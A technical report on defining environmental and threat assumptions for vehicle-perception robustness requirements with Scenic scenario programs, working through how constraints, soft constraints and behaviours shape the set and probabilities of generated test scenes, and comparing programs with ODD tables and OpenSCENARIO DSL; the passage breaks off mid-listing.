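# Scenario programs as definitions of environmental and threat assumptions in robustness requirements for vehicle perception

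## What a robustness requirement has to define

A vehicle that brakes or steers by itself relies on perception, software that uses camera images and other sensor readings to work out what is on the road and where. Its core is usually a neural network, which developers train on labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a car looks like. Such a network can do well on ordinary pictures but miss a car in heavy rain or one standing at an odd angle to the kerb. A robustness requirement states the conditions under which perception must keep working.

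A scenario program is one way to state that set. It is a computer program, written in a language such as Scenic, that randomly generates traffic scenes, including the positions of the cars, the weather and the behavior of other road users.

Precise requirements for machine vision are scarce. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) explain why in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*: engineers use machine learning for vision because they cannot specify the task. Nobody can write down what makes a patch of pixels a car, but an engineer can still write a robustness requirement that defines the circumstances in which missing the car counts as a fault.

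### Four missing parts

The requirement "the camera shall detect vehicles in adverse conditions" leaves four things undefined. Two competent teams could each build a test from it, and the same car could pass one test and fail the other.

A robustness requirement has to define the *system* it covers, because "the camera" might mean the lens and image sensor, the neural network behind them, or the whole chain down to the brakes. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) discusses an automated braking system with two components, a learned pedestrian detector and a braking controller that follows fixed logic. If the detector loses a pedestrian for one frame and finds her in the next, it has failed a requirement about the detector, but the system may well have met a requirement about braking.

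The word "detect" does not specify the *property*, the condition on behaviour that each test checks. By contrast, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position. This gives a tester a distance, a class of object and an idea of what counts as a correct answer.

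"Adverse conditions" is the worst of the four gaps. The phrase is used in place of a defined *perturbation space*, the set of conditions under which the system must still perform. Shahbeigi and colleagues close this gap by ending their requirement with a reference to a table. Each row is one combination of things that can go wrong with a camera, such as a displaced sensor, dirt or a scratched lens. The table for faults that arise in use has 108 rows after they removed the impossible combinations. They argue that engineers should not write performance and robustness requirements separately, because a robustness requirement is a performance requirement plus an explicit set of conditions.

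Finally, a requirement has to define an *acceptance criterion*, the rule that turns test results into pass or fail, because "shall" does not supply one. The criterion has to specify how often the system must succeed, such as every time or 99 times in 100, and how many tests are needed to show that. For example, Hu and colleagues derive a requirement that recognition accuracy on images with artificial frost must be no lower than on the original images, as long as the visual change is at most 0.84. The scale starts at 0, for changes that do not degrade the picture to a human eye, and the threshold comes from experiments in which about 2,000 people tried to recognise objects in altered images. A machine can check this requirement, but the number measures how much worse the picture looks, so an engineer cannot convert it into an amount of frost on a windscreen.

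Requirements engineers can write most of this as *D, S ⊨ R*, a notation that Bennaceur and colleagues take from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. It means that the requirement *R* is satisfied whenever the domain assumptions *D* hold and the machine behaves according to its specification *S*. The perturbation space belongs in *D*, the system in *S* and the property in *R*. The acceptance criterion has no obvious place in the notation, because ⊨ does not allow for partial satisfaction. A trained network will fail somewhere in a large enough set of conditions, so a usable requirement also has to specify how much failure is acceptable.

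A vague *D* leaves it unclear whether a failure counts against the system. Bennaceur and colleagues call a failure valid if it happens under admissible assumptions and spurious if it happens outside them. They give a pedestrian missed in extreme fog as an example of a case where the engineer should revisit the assumptions. If the only written assumption is "adverse conditions" and a supplier's detector fails in fog, the supplier and the customer can disagree about whether that phrase covers fog so thick, and the requirement gives them no way to settle it.

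An exact but narrow set of test conditions also causes problems. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, found that small variations in its tests had a very large effect on how driver-assistance systems performed. In Auto Express's *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*, Euro NCAP representative Palao said that some manufacturers had been tuning their systems for the tests, to the detriment of real driving. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols therefore add variations such as roadside clutter, obstruction and glare (*Verification conditions for robustness layers*, 2026).

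### Why a limit on pixel changes does not describe rain

A digital image is a list of numbers, each a brightness from 0 to 255. One well-developed way to define a perturbation space exactly is to include every image whose numbers each differ from the original's by no more than a small fixed limit. The network's answer must stay right for all of these images. Robey's thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255 for small colour photographs, written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ 8/255, where δ is the list of changes. An ordinarily trained network classified 94.0 per cent of the untouched test photographs correctly, but only 0.01 per cent when a search algorithm chose the worst changes it could find within the limit.

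So the weakness is real, and any replacement for the definition should let anyone compute, as this one does, whether one image lies within the limit of another. But the set can exclude ordinary changes to a scene. If a white car is parked half a metre further from the kerb than usual, a strip of the image that used to show grey asphalt at a brightness of, say, 90 now shows bodywork at 230. Those pixels have changed by 140 steps, more than seventeen times the limit, so the image is far outside the set although nothing unusual has happened on the road.

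Raising the limit to 140 would make the requirement impossible for any detector to meet. No brightness is more than 128 steps from mid-grey, so the enlarged set would include a uniformly grey picture with no car in it. Rain and posters raise the same difficulty. Rain dims the light, streaks the lens and makes the road reflective, and these changes happen together and are consistent with one another. A poster on the side of a van completely replaces one patch of the image, leaves the rest unchanged, and stretches as the van turns. Any per-pixel limit that allows these pictures also allows meaningless ones.

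Researchers who work on formal guarantees see the mismatch too. Randomized smoothing is a method that adds random noise to an image many times, takes the most common answer, and derives a distance within which that answer provably cannot change. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, call the resulting region "a poor match for natural variations", because it extends equally in every direction while real images vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most. They shape the noise instead by looking at how an image's 500 nearest neighbours in a data set differ from one another. On photographs of faces, where the network had to recognise a smile, they could certify a correct answer for 92 per cent of test images at one noise setting, against 45 per cent with ordinary noise. (The setting scales different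 quantities in the two methods, so the regions behind those percentages are not the same size.)

This is progress on the mathematics, but it leaves a requirements author without a written description of what the region contains, because the region is derived from data. A safety assessor cannot look up whether it includes a wet road at dusk.

The alternative is to describe changes to the road scene itself. *Semantic variables* are quantities that mean something to a person looking at the scene, such as the position and heading of a car, its colour, the weather, and the time of day. A perturbation space over such variables is a set of combinations of their values. The parked car example above needs only one variable, the car's distance from the kerb. However, somebody has to choose the variables and their ranges, and there is no natural standard for choosing them. *Semantic Robustness Certification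 for Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic variation lacks a standard quantitative ground truth. For example, there is no accepted way to compare half a metre of displacement with a millimetre of rain.

### Weather and attackers

An *environmental assumption* describes conditions that arise without anyone intending the system to fail, such as weather, traffic and road layout. A *threat assumption* describes what an attacker can place, change or know. The same variable can fall under either, depending on who chooses its values and for what purpose. Rain is normally an environmental condition, and an adversarial poster is normally a threat. But in the experiments of *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026), a search algorithm adjusts the intensity, direction, blur and density of synthetic rain until an image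 classifier misclassifies the picture, so the rain belongs under a threat assumption about an attacker who can edit images.

The difference between environmental and threat assumptions matters most for probabilities. Suppose a detector misses a van only when a particular pattern hangs on its side at a particular angle, and chance would produce this arrangement once in a hundred thousand encounters. The fault is close to negligible if only chance is at work, but an attacker who knows about it will produce the arrangement every time. A requirement that averages over environmental and adversarial conditions together hides the failures an attacker would look for.

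Practitioners have not settled on a way to write this down. Those who took part in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) discussed cybersecurity as one quality requirement, and accuracy by day, by night and in fog under the separate heading of system performance. Shahbeigi and colleagues put the two together in a table of camera noise factors, which lists "malicious attacks" next to windshield distortion and unstable power and gives attacks two possible states, normal and true. The entry is enough to keep attacks under consideration, but a tester cannot build a test from "true", because it could mean a sticker on a sign, a laser pointed at the lens or a tampered image file, and each needs a different test.

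### Scenes, programs and a three-line example

In automated vehicle testing, a *scene* is one arrangement of objects and conditions at a single moment, with every value fixed. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses *scenario* to mean a sequence of scenes over a span of time. Scenic's designers use the same word for a probability distribution over scenes, so *scenario program* is a safer term for the program itself.

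The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends an automated driving function to operate. The ODD now has legal weight. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The perturbation space of a single requirement often covers only part of the ODD. It may also need to include things that an ODD description has no category for, such as an object an attacker might hang on a van.

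A *simulator* is software that turns a scene into input for the perception system, typically a rendered camera image. Researchers have used the video game Grand Theft Auto V and the open-source driving simulator CARLA for this.

In a probabilistic programming language, a value can be a fixed number or a random choice, such as "a distance between 20 and 40 metres". A program therefore defines a probability distribution over results, and each run draws one result from it.

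Here is a complete program in Scenic's current syntax, from Scenic's own tutorial:

```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import Car
ego = new Car
new Car
```

Line 1 loads the definition of a car from the *world library* for Grand Theft Auto V, which is imported code that also contains the map of the game's roads. Line 2 creates a car and gives it the special name `ego`, which makes it the scene's reference point and the camera's position. Line 3 creates another car. Together, the lines describe one car seen from another, somewhere on the road.

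Most of that meaning comes from the library. Its definition of `Car` places each car at a uniformly random point on a road, faces it in the direction of traffic, picks its model from several, and requires it to be visible to the camera. An author can override these defaults to narrow the scenario, for instance by placing the second car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side. Conditions can also apply to the whole scene. An example in CARLA's documentation requires the action to take place more than 80 metres from any intersection. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the range from very general to completely specific programs with "a car on the road", "a badly-parked car", which no pixel limit could express, and a car at exact coordinates.

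### Where the idea came from

Scenic began at the University of California, Berkeley, with a technical report in April 2018 and a 2019 paper at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. In the early papers, line 2 appears as `ego = Car`; version 3 of the language made the word `new` compulsory, according to Scenic's release notes. Scenic's original purpose was to produce training and test images. Twelve cars placed at random on a map end up sideways or inside one another, so the designers wanted a readable way to specify plausible images, such as bumper-to-bumper traffic.

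Fremont, Ghosh and colleagues raised the idea of using a program as a specification early on, as an aside in *Scenic*, a manuscript from September 2018. Near the end of the introduction, they suggested that the language could define "a distribution over environments under which the system is expected to work" with high probability. They added that combining the scene generator with the system under test yields one closed program, whose properties might then be proved. In the 2020 journal version, Fremont and colleagues made specification central to their case for the language and extended Scenic from still scenes to behaviour over time. They also proposed writing a vehicle's whole ODD as one very general program and searching it for failures.

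Requirements engineers have since adopted Scenic. Bennaceur and colleagues used it with CARLA to build their braking example, varying the weather and the size and clothing of pedestrians. Their method explores only the domain features that someone has made explicit, and they claim no completeness beyond those features.

This history raises two questions. Can a scenario program serve as the definition of a perturbation space, so that the supplier and the customer arguing about fog could settle their dispute by checking whether the program can generate the scene? If so, how can a reviewer who did not write the program tell whether it is a good definition?

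## How a program defines a set of scenes and their probabilities

A supplier and a customer must agree on what a scenario program's text means before they can consult it about fog. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, each run of a Scenic program produces a scene, including values for global parameters such as the weather. If things in the scene move, the run also produces a *policy*, a rule that picks their actions moment by moment. Fremont and colleagues define a program's meaning as a probability distribution over these scene-policy pairs. The distribution excludes runs that break any of the program's constraints and scales up the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add to one.

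Most of a program means what an English speaker would expect. In the few places where it doesn't, an author can easily define a different set of scenes than they intended, or the right scenes with the wrong probabilities.

### Random values, defaults and the order of evaluation

Scenic has several ways to write a random value. `Range(20, 40)` makes all numbers between 20 and 40 equally likely. `Uniform` picks from a list, `Discrete` picks from a list with weights, and `Normal` draws from a bell curve. When Scenic reaches such an expression, it draws one sample, and a variable assigned to the expression holds that sample for the rest of the run. Fremont and colleagues give a two-line example of what follows from this:

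```
x = Range(0, 1)
y = (x, x)
```

A reader might take `y` to be a random point in a square. But Scenic draws `x` once and uses it twice, so `y` always lies on the square's diagonal, a line with no area at all. The same slip on a road looks quite innocent:

```
wiggle = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = new Car facing wiggle relative to roadDirection
new Car visible, facing wiggle relative to roadDirection
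```

In this program both cars are askew by the same angle, so a scene with one car turned 3 degrees left and the other 3 degrees right is impossible. If a detector failed on that scene, its supplier could correctly say that the scene lies outside the definition. The author presumably wanted each car to have its own angle. Writing `resample(wiggle)` in the last line draws a new angle, as Fremont and colleagues do in their own two-car program.

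Scenic evaluates a default value in a class definition again for each new object. If the class contains `weight: Range(1, 5)`, Scenic draws a separate weight for every object, whereas objects that take their weight from a shared variable all get the same one. In the library for Grand Theft Auto V, each car independently receives one of 13 models, with equal probability, and a colour drawn according to statistics on real cars.

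The phrases that follow a class name, such as `facing ...` or `ahead of ego by 10`, are *specifiers*, and they can appear in any order. Each one needs the values of certain properties and supplies the values of others. For example, if a program places a car `left of spot by 0.5`, where `spot` is a random point on the kerb, the car's near side is half a metre from the kerb. Scenic needs the car's width to compute the position of its centre, and the width by default depends on the model. Scenic builds a graph of these dependencies and sorts it, then evaluates the model first, the width second and the position third. A car 1.8 metres wide has its centre 1.4 metres from the kerb, and a bus 2.5 metres wide has its centre 1.75 metres from it. Position and model are therefore correlated, even though the program doesn't explicitly specify a correlation.

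Scenic rejects a program if two specifiers fix the same property, or if the dependencies form a cycle. For example, `new Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection` fails because the car's position depends on its heading, while the direction of the road depends on the car's position. Some specifiers set a value that other specifiers can override. For example, `on road` fixes the position and sets the heading to the direction of traffic there, but an explicit `facing 20 deg` overrides that heading. Fixed and overridable values both take precedence over the class default.

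Global parameters hold settings that don't belong to any single object, such as the weather. Scenic passes the value in `param weather = 'RAIN'` to the simulator without interpreting it, so the simulator determines what 'RAIN' looks like. The Grand Theft Auto interface accepts 14 kinds of weather. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, the command-line option `--param weather SNOW` overrides the value in the file. This changes the distribution the program defines without changing the file.

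### What an author can do without "if"

Outside behaviours, which come later, a Scenic program may not branch on a random value. An author cannot write "if it is raining, leave a longer gap", or loop over a random number of cars. Fremont and colleagues imposed this restriction to make sampling more efficient, and Scenic's tutorial notes that authors can often work around it, for instance by filtering a list and picking a random element from what remains. Arithmetic also works. In the following program, drivers leave 20 metres more in rain:

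```
rain = Discrete({0: 0.7, 1: 0.3})
gap = Range(10, 40) + 20 * rain
param rainLevel = rain
ego = new Car
new Car ahead of ego by gap
```

The import line is missing, and the world library would have to translate `rainLevel` into simulated weather. It rains in 30 per cent of scenes. The following distance is 10 to 40 metres on a dry road and 30 to 60 metres on a wet one.

### A limit on distance changes how often it rains

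Suppose the author now decides that cars more than 40 metres away are of no interest, and adds a line at the end:

```
require gap <= 40
```

A `require` statement imposes a *hard constraint*, a condition that every generated scene must meet. Scenic's term is "requirement", but this report uses "constraint" to avoid confusion with the robustness requirement that the program serves. In a simple case, if `x` is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, adding `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1.

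In the rain program, the line that limits the gap to 40 metres also lowers the share of wet scenes from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent, although it does not contain the word "rain". Of every 100 scenes that the program draws, 70 are dry, and all of these are kept because their gaps are at most 40 metres. The other 30 are wet, with gaps spread evenly from 30 to 60 metres, so only 10 are kept. That leaves 80 scenes, of which 10 are wet. A customer who reads `0.3` in the first line, and who may have checked it against weather records, will believe that the tests include more than twice as much rain as they do.

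The ban on branching makes this mistake more likely. An author who wants wet-weather gaps of at least 30 metres might draw every gap from `Range(10, 40)` and then write `require rain == 0 or gap >= 30`. This discards two thirds of the wet scenes and none of the dry ones, so the share of wet scenes is again 12.5 per cent, even though the requirement looks like a rule about how people drive in the rain.

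Scenic applies some constraints that the program doesn't state. By default, it discards scenes in which objects overlap or extend outside the region that should contain them, which was the road in the experiments of Fremont and colleagues. The figures above assume a long straight road. On a winding road, a car placed 50 metres straight ahead will often be off the road, so Scenic discards more of the scenes with long gaps. In this program, those are the rainy scenes, so the share of rain drops below 30 per cent even without the program's last line.

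### The same scenes with different odds

The author could have kept the rain at 30 per cent by drawing the right distance in the first place:

```
gap = Range(10, 40) * (1 - rain) + Range(30, 40) * rain
```

With this line in place of the old one and no constraint, the straight-road program generates dry scenes with gaps of 10 to 40 metres and wet scenes with gaps of 30 to 40 metres. The version with the constraint can generate exactly the same scenes, and the two differ only in how often it rains.

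The two programs have the same *support*, the set of scenes a program can generate whatever their probability, but not the same *distribution*, which also says how likely the different parts of that set are. (With continuous quantities "can generate" needs a little care, because the chance of a gap of exactly 25 metres is zero. The support includes that gap because gaps arbitrarily close to it have some chance of occurring.)

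The argument about fog concerns support. If the program can generate fog that thick, the detector's failure counts, however rarely such fog occurs. A requirement that the detector succeed in every scene also depends only on the support. A requirement that it succeed in 99 scenes out of 100 depends on the distribution, so the two versions can give opposite results for the same detector. For example, a detector might miss no cars in dry scenes but miss a car in 5 per cent of wet scenes. If 12.5 per cent of scenes are wet, it fails in 0.6 per cent of all scenes and meets the requirement. If 30 per cent are wet, it fails in 1.5 per cent and does not meet the requirement.

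A program's support can also be far larger than one would guess from its output. The statement `mutate taxi` quickly produces variations on a recorded scene by adding random noise to the taxi's position and heading. The noise follows a bell curve, with a default standard deviation of 1 metre along each horizontal axis. Because the curve never reaches zero, the support includes scenes with the taxi shifted 5 or even 50 metres to one side, unless a constraint forbids them. Before any constraints apply, a sideways shift of 5 metres or more occurs about once in 1.7 million scenes. Such rare scenes are harmless for a requirement about frequencies, but a requirement that covers every scene in the support commits the supplier to detecting taxis in very unlikely positions. For values that the author draws directly, `TruncatedNormal` avoids this problem by cutting off the tails of the bell curve at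 stated limits.

### How Scenic draws a scene that meets the constraints

Scenic applies constraints by *rejection sampling*. It draws all the random values, checks the constraints, and if any fail, discards the scene and draws again. The method is crude, but it samples from exactly the distribution the program defines and works with any condition an author can write. If a fraction *a* of draws pass, a valid scene takes 1/*a* attempts on average, so the rain program with its constraint takes an average of 1.25 attempts.

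Rejection sampling needs more attempts when valid scenes are rare, and it runs for ever if there are none. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. According to Scenic's reference pages, the function that generates a scene stops with an error after 2,000 attempts by default. That error is weak evidence that a program has no valid scenes. If each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a valid scene, about 37 per cent of calls still end in the error, because 0.9995 to the power of 2,000 is about 0.37.

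Before drawing a scene, Scenic also *prunes* positions that could only lead to a rejection, which saves attempts. If a car must be entirely on the road and is 1.8 metres wide, its centre must be at least 0.9 metres from the edge, so Scenic can shrink the region it draws the centre from. If the program requires a second car that faces a particular way and is within a certain distance, Scenic can drop every stretch of road that has no suitably oriented stretch within that distance. It can also drop roads too narrow for a group of cars side by side, unless another road is close enough to hold some of them. In scenarios with movement, a car that must reach a junction within 10 seconds and never exceeds 15 metres per second cannot start more than 150 metres away. Fremont and colleagues found that pruning could cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more. Pruning removes only positions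 that the constraints would have excluded anyway, so it does not change the distribution, and a reviewer can ignore it when working out what a program means.

### Soft constraints and a coin

Scenic has *soft constraints* for conditions that should hold in most scenes but not all, for example that the car ahead is at least partly in shade. The line `require[0.9] B` enforces the condition *B* with probability 0.9 and ignores it otherwise. According to the *Statements Reference*, *B* then holds "with at least that probability".

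Whether it does so depends on what Scenic does after a scene fails. Suppose *B* would hold in 20 per cent of scenes without the constraint. Scenic tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to enforce *B*, then draws scenes until one passes. When a scene fails, Scenic could keep the result of the toss or toss again.

If it keeps the result, the constraint applies in 90 per cent of cases, and every scene in those cases satisfies *B*. In the other 10 per cent, the constraint does not apply, and *B* holds by chance in 20 per cent of those scenes.

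0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

If the coin is tossed again at every attempt, an attempt that satisfies *B* is accepted whatever the coin shows, and such attempts make up 20 per cent of the total. An attempt that violates *B* is accepted only if the coin has switched the constraint off, and such attempts make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent of the total. So 28 per cent of attempts are accepted, and *B* holds in 20 out of every 28 accepted attempts.

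0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.71

This is well short of the promised 90 per cent. A toss that enforces the condition usually leads to a rejected scene, and the next toss may turn the constraint off, so more than one in ten accepted scenes are made without it. Suppose the constraint is enforced with probability *p* and the condition holds in a fraction *q* of unconstrained scenes. If the first toss is kept until a scene is accepted, the condition holds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, which is never less than *p*. If the toss is repeated after each rejection, the probability is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)), which is less than *p* whenever *q* is below *p*/(1 + *p*). For *p* = 0.9, the result would therefore fall below 90 per cent for any condition that holds in fewer than about 47 per cent of unconstrained scenes, and these are the conditions for which an author is most likely to need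 a soft constraint.

The published semantics of Scenic and the tool itself treat `require[p] B` differently. In the formal semantics of Fremont and colleagues, each run of the program enforces *B* with probability *p* and otherwise ignores the requirement. The semantics then discards runs that violate an enforced constraint and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Taken literally, this is equivalent to deciding again after each rejection whether to enforce *B*. In the example, where *p* is 0.9 and *B* would hold in 20 per cent of scenes without the requirement, *B* then holds in 71 per cent, although Fremont and colleagues write that the rule "clearly ensures" a probability of at least *p*. *Scene Generation* describes what the tool does. Scenic decides once per sample which constraints to enforce, then draws the values and checks them, and after a rejection it repeats only the drawing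 and checking. *B* therefore holds in 92 per cent of scenes. A user who wanted exactly 90 per cent could write `require[0.875] B`, but would first need to know the 20 per cent figure.

The share of scenes that satisfy *B* can still fall below the specified probability if a test script retries failed calls. When *B* is very rare, a call that enforces it may reach the limit of 2,000 attempts and raise an error. If the script catches the error and calls again, the tool makes a new random choice about whether to enforce *B*. For a condition that holds in one scene in 2,000, this retrying means that about 85 per cent of the scenes generated with `require[0.9]` satisfy the condition.

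### Behaviours, and runs that vanish

To make a car drive, an author gives it a *behaviour*, a small routine that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions such as braking or steering at each time step. Behaviours may branch on random values, which they draw while the simulation is running. The point at which a behaviour draws a value affects the resulting distribution. In an example from Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, a driver brakes when a pedestrian comes within a threshold distance. The behaviour draws this distance once, at the start, from between 4 and 7 metres, but it draws the braking strength anew at every time step, from a narrow bell curve around 0.8. The threshold therefore varies from driver to driver, representing different levels of caution, while each driver's braking strength fluctuates and averages about 0.8 over any long stop. A driver who brakes weakly from start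 to finish is practically absent from the distribution. To include one, the author has to have the behaviour draw the braking strength once, at the start, as it does the threshold.

Together, the behaviours form the policy, which Fremont and colleagues define as a function from the scene's history to the next actions. The simulator's physics then determines how far a braking car slides, and the system under test controls the ego car, whose actions affect how the others respond. When a scene includes movement, the program therefore defines only the starting scenes and the policies, and the distribution of what happens also depends on the simulator and the vehicle. For a still picture, the program alone defines the distribution of scenes.

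In Scenic, a programmer can constrain a simulation over time by writing `require always` for a condition that must hold at every step, or `require eventually` for one that must hold at some point. A behaviour can also have a *precondition*, which Scenic checks when the behaviour starts, and *invariants*, which it checks at each step while the behaviour runs. If any of these checks fails, Scenic by default discards the simulation and samples a new one.

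Suppose a braking system is tested in simulations where the ego car drives towards a junction, with a stationary car on the way. The author wants to study what happens at the junction, and adds `require eventually ego in intersection` to skip runs that never get there. In 1,000 simulations, the ego car hits the stationary car 50 times and stops there. It reaches the junction in the other 950 and brakes too late in 30 of them. The true failure rate is therefore 80 in 1,000, or 8 per cent. Scenic discards the 50 early crashes because the ego car never reached the junction, so the tester sees 30 failures in 950 runs, about 3.2 per cent. A `require always` condition that rules out collisions would remove every crash from the results.

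In the notation *D, S ⊨ R*, the author has included the machine's behaviour in the domain assumptions *D*. The system can then avoid a recorded failure by violating an assumption. Comparisons between suppliers also become less reliable, because two systems tested with the same file have different runs discarded and so are tested under different conditions.

This can happen even when the constraint does not mention the ego car. Scenic's example of a lane-following behaviour has the invariant that the car is on the road. If the system under test cuts in and forces a car with this behaviour onto the verge, the invariant fails and Scenic discards the run, along with the evidence of bad driving. Fremont and colleagues show how the behaviour can catch the violation and steer back onto the road, which keeps the run. An author can also use `terminate when` followed by a condition to end a run without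 discarding it, and `record` to save measurements. But Scenic checks constraints before it acts on a termination, so if a violation and a termination condition occur in the same time step, it discards the run.

With `do choose`, an author lists several sub-scenarios with weights, and Scenic picks randomly among those whose preconditions hold at that moment. In an example from Fremont and colleagues, a driver running a red light has weight 2, and a jaywalker and a parked car have weight 1 each. The parked car is impossible on a road without a shoulder, so the chance of a red-light runner there rises from a half to two thirds. The choice itself discards a run only if every option is impossible, so roads without a shoulder keep their share of the runs.

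Before version 3.0, when a simulation was rejected, Scenic by default retried from the same starting scene, up to a total of 100 simulations. It now tries one simulation and, if that is rejected, generates a new scene, because further attempts "might well fail in the same way", according to Scenic's release notes. This change can alter the probabilities of scenes. For example, if 30 per cent of starting scenes are wet, and a constraint discards half of the wet simulations at random and none of the dry ones, the old default keeps wet runs at about 30 per cent of valid runs, because nearly every wet start eventually produces one. The new default reduces them to 15 in 85, or 17.6 per cent. The new default is closer to the formal definition, in which discarding a run also discards its starting scene. But the pass rate of an old test could change after an upgrade even if the program and the detector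 stayed the same.

### What changed in Scenic 3

Several other changes in version 3.0 altered which scenes a given program can produce. Earlier versions treated the world as flat and objects as rectangular boxes. An object counted as visible from another if any part of its box lay within a certain distance and angle, even if it was a car completely hidden behind a lorry. A requirement to detect visible cars would therefore have included cars that were impossible to detect. Scenic 3 uses three-dimensional geometry and the actual shapes of objects, and it traces rays to find what blocks the view.

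The new version also dropped the default rule that every object must be visible from the ego car. Some libraries, including the one for Grand Theft Auto V, restore the rule for cars. Elsewhere, a program that relied on it now has a larger support, which includes scenes with cars behind the camera or out of range. Scenic now checks exactly whether an object lies within its region, whereas before it tested only the corners. Constraints over time can now combine "always", "eventually" and "until" with "and", "or" and "not", in a notation called linear temporal logic. The expression `require always A implies B` means that *B* must hold in every time step in which *A* holds, while `require (always A) implies B` means that *B* must hold only at the first step, and only if *A* holds throughout.

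The latest release of Scenic, 3.1.1, is dated 7 May 2026 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The release notes for 3.1.0 mention no change to sampling or to the meaning of constraints, but two of the bug fixes affect the content of scenes. Objects now get their starting velocity from their speed and orientation, as the documentation had always described, instead of starting at zero by default. The other fix corrects the road direction on shoulders and inside junctions, where Scenic 3.0 could return a heading of 0, which is due north. A car stopped on the shoulder of an east-west road, and meant to face along the traffic, could therefore stand at right angles to it. A requirement that cites a program should name the version of Scenic, the world library, the map and any command-line options, or the two parties may generate different scenes from the same program.

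## Choosing between a program and other notations

The supplier and the customer in the fog dispute could use more careful prose, a table of permitted conditions, or constraints that software can check instead of a program. The car industry has published standards for tables and constraints. A safety assessor will probably find most of these alternatives easier to read than Scenic, so the supplier and the customer need a reason to choose a program.

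### What happens when prose becomes a formula

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts from a prose ODD that allows the system to operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Shakeri rewrites this as three statements about *attributes*, quantities that have a value at each time and place. The road type must be "motorway", the presence of a pedestrian must be false, and the speed must be less than 60 km/h.

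Rewriting the prose as a formula changes the ODD in two ways. The formula excludes a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h, which the prose allows, but this hardly matters. The change to the pedestrian clause is more serious, because the prose describes roads that pedestrians may not use, whereas the formula describes roads with no pedestrian on them. If a driver breaks down and walks along the hard shoulder, the scene is inside the prose ODD but outside the formal one, so a missed detection is a valid failure under the prose and a spurious one under the formula. Shakeri kept the example simple on purpose, but anyone who formalises a requirement could make this slip. A reviewer can at least see the choice in the formula and object to it.

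Shakeri also distinguishes the ODD from the *operational domain*, which is all the conditions a vehicle might meet. The ODD is the part of that domain that one particular system can handle. A so-called "ODD taxonomy" is therefore a list of attributes for describing the operational domain. BSI's *PAS 1883* is a British example. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for such a taxonomy and for the format of an ODD definition that uses it.

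### Tables that a solver can check

ASAM (2025), an industry association for automotive data formats, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard in April 2025. Authors can write an OpenODD definition as a spreadsheet, in the constraint language OpenSCENARIO DSL, or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values, and can translate it between these formats. In its earlier concept document, ASAM required every situation to be either in the ODD or out of it. Authors can define vague words with numbers. In one of the document's examples, rain is heavy when more than 5 millimetres fall per hour in drops more than 1 millimetre across.

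*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML definitions of an ODD into formulas for a *solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. In the paper's example, a parking assistant supports curved parking areas longer than 12 metres, but not areas with a puddle or snow that are on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a snowy, curved, 13-metre area on the shoulder, the solver finds a contradiction, so the situation is outside the ODD. The tool can also check an ODD on its own for contradictions. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations in tests on batches of 10 to 5,000, with one ODD of 6 variables and another of 1,000.

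The supplier and the customer need this kind of ruling about fog. They would still have to agree on an attribute for fog, such as visibility in metres, and how to measure it.

### One scenario in three notations

Consider the rain example from the previous section. A car with a camera follows another car in the same lane at a distance of 10 to 40 metres, or at least 30 metres if it is raining. In the YAML style of Rafie and colleagues, an author could write:

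```
in_lane:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    same_lane: true
too_far:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    gap: > 40 m
too_close:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    gap: < 10 m
too_close_in_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rain: true
    gap: < 30 m
following:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - in_lane
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - too_far
    - too_close
    - too_close_in_rain
```

Someone who has never programmed can follow this, and a solver can check whether any combination of values is allowed. But the text doesn't represent the cars themselves, so a reader has to be told separately that `gap` is the distance from the front of one car to the back of another. ASAM's concept document likewise distinguishes an ODD, which describes an operating environment, from a scenario, which adds the behaviour of individual road users.

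OpenSCENARIO DSL, which ASAM published in 2022, is a language for scenarios. One of its forerunners was M-SDL, a "mostly declarative" language from the testing company Foretellix. *Declarative* means that the author states what must be true of a scenario and leaves it to a tool to construct one. The following version uses the same style as a listing by Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*:

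```
scenario traffic.follow:
    v1: car
    v2: car
    rain: bool
    gap: length
    keep(gap in [10..40]m)
    keep(not rain or gap >= 30m)

    do parallel():
        v2.drive()
        v1.drive() with:
            lane(same_as: v2, at: start)
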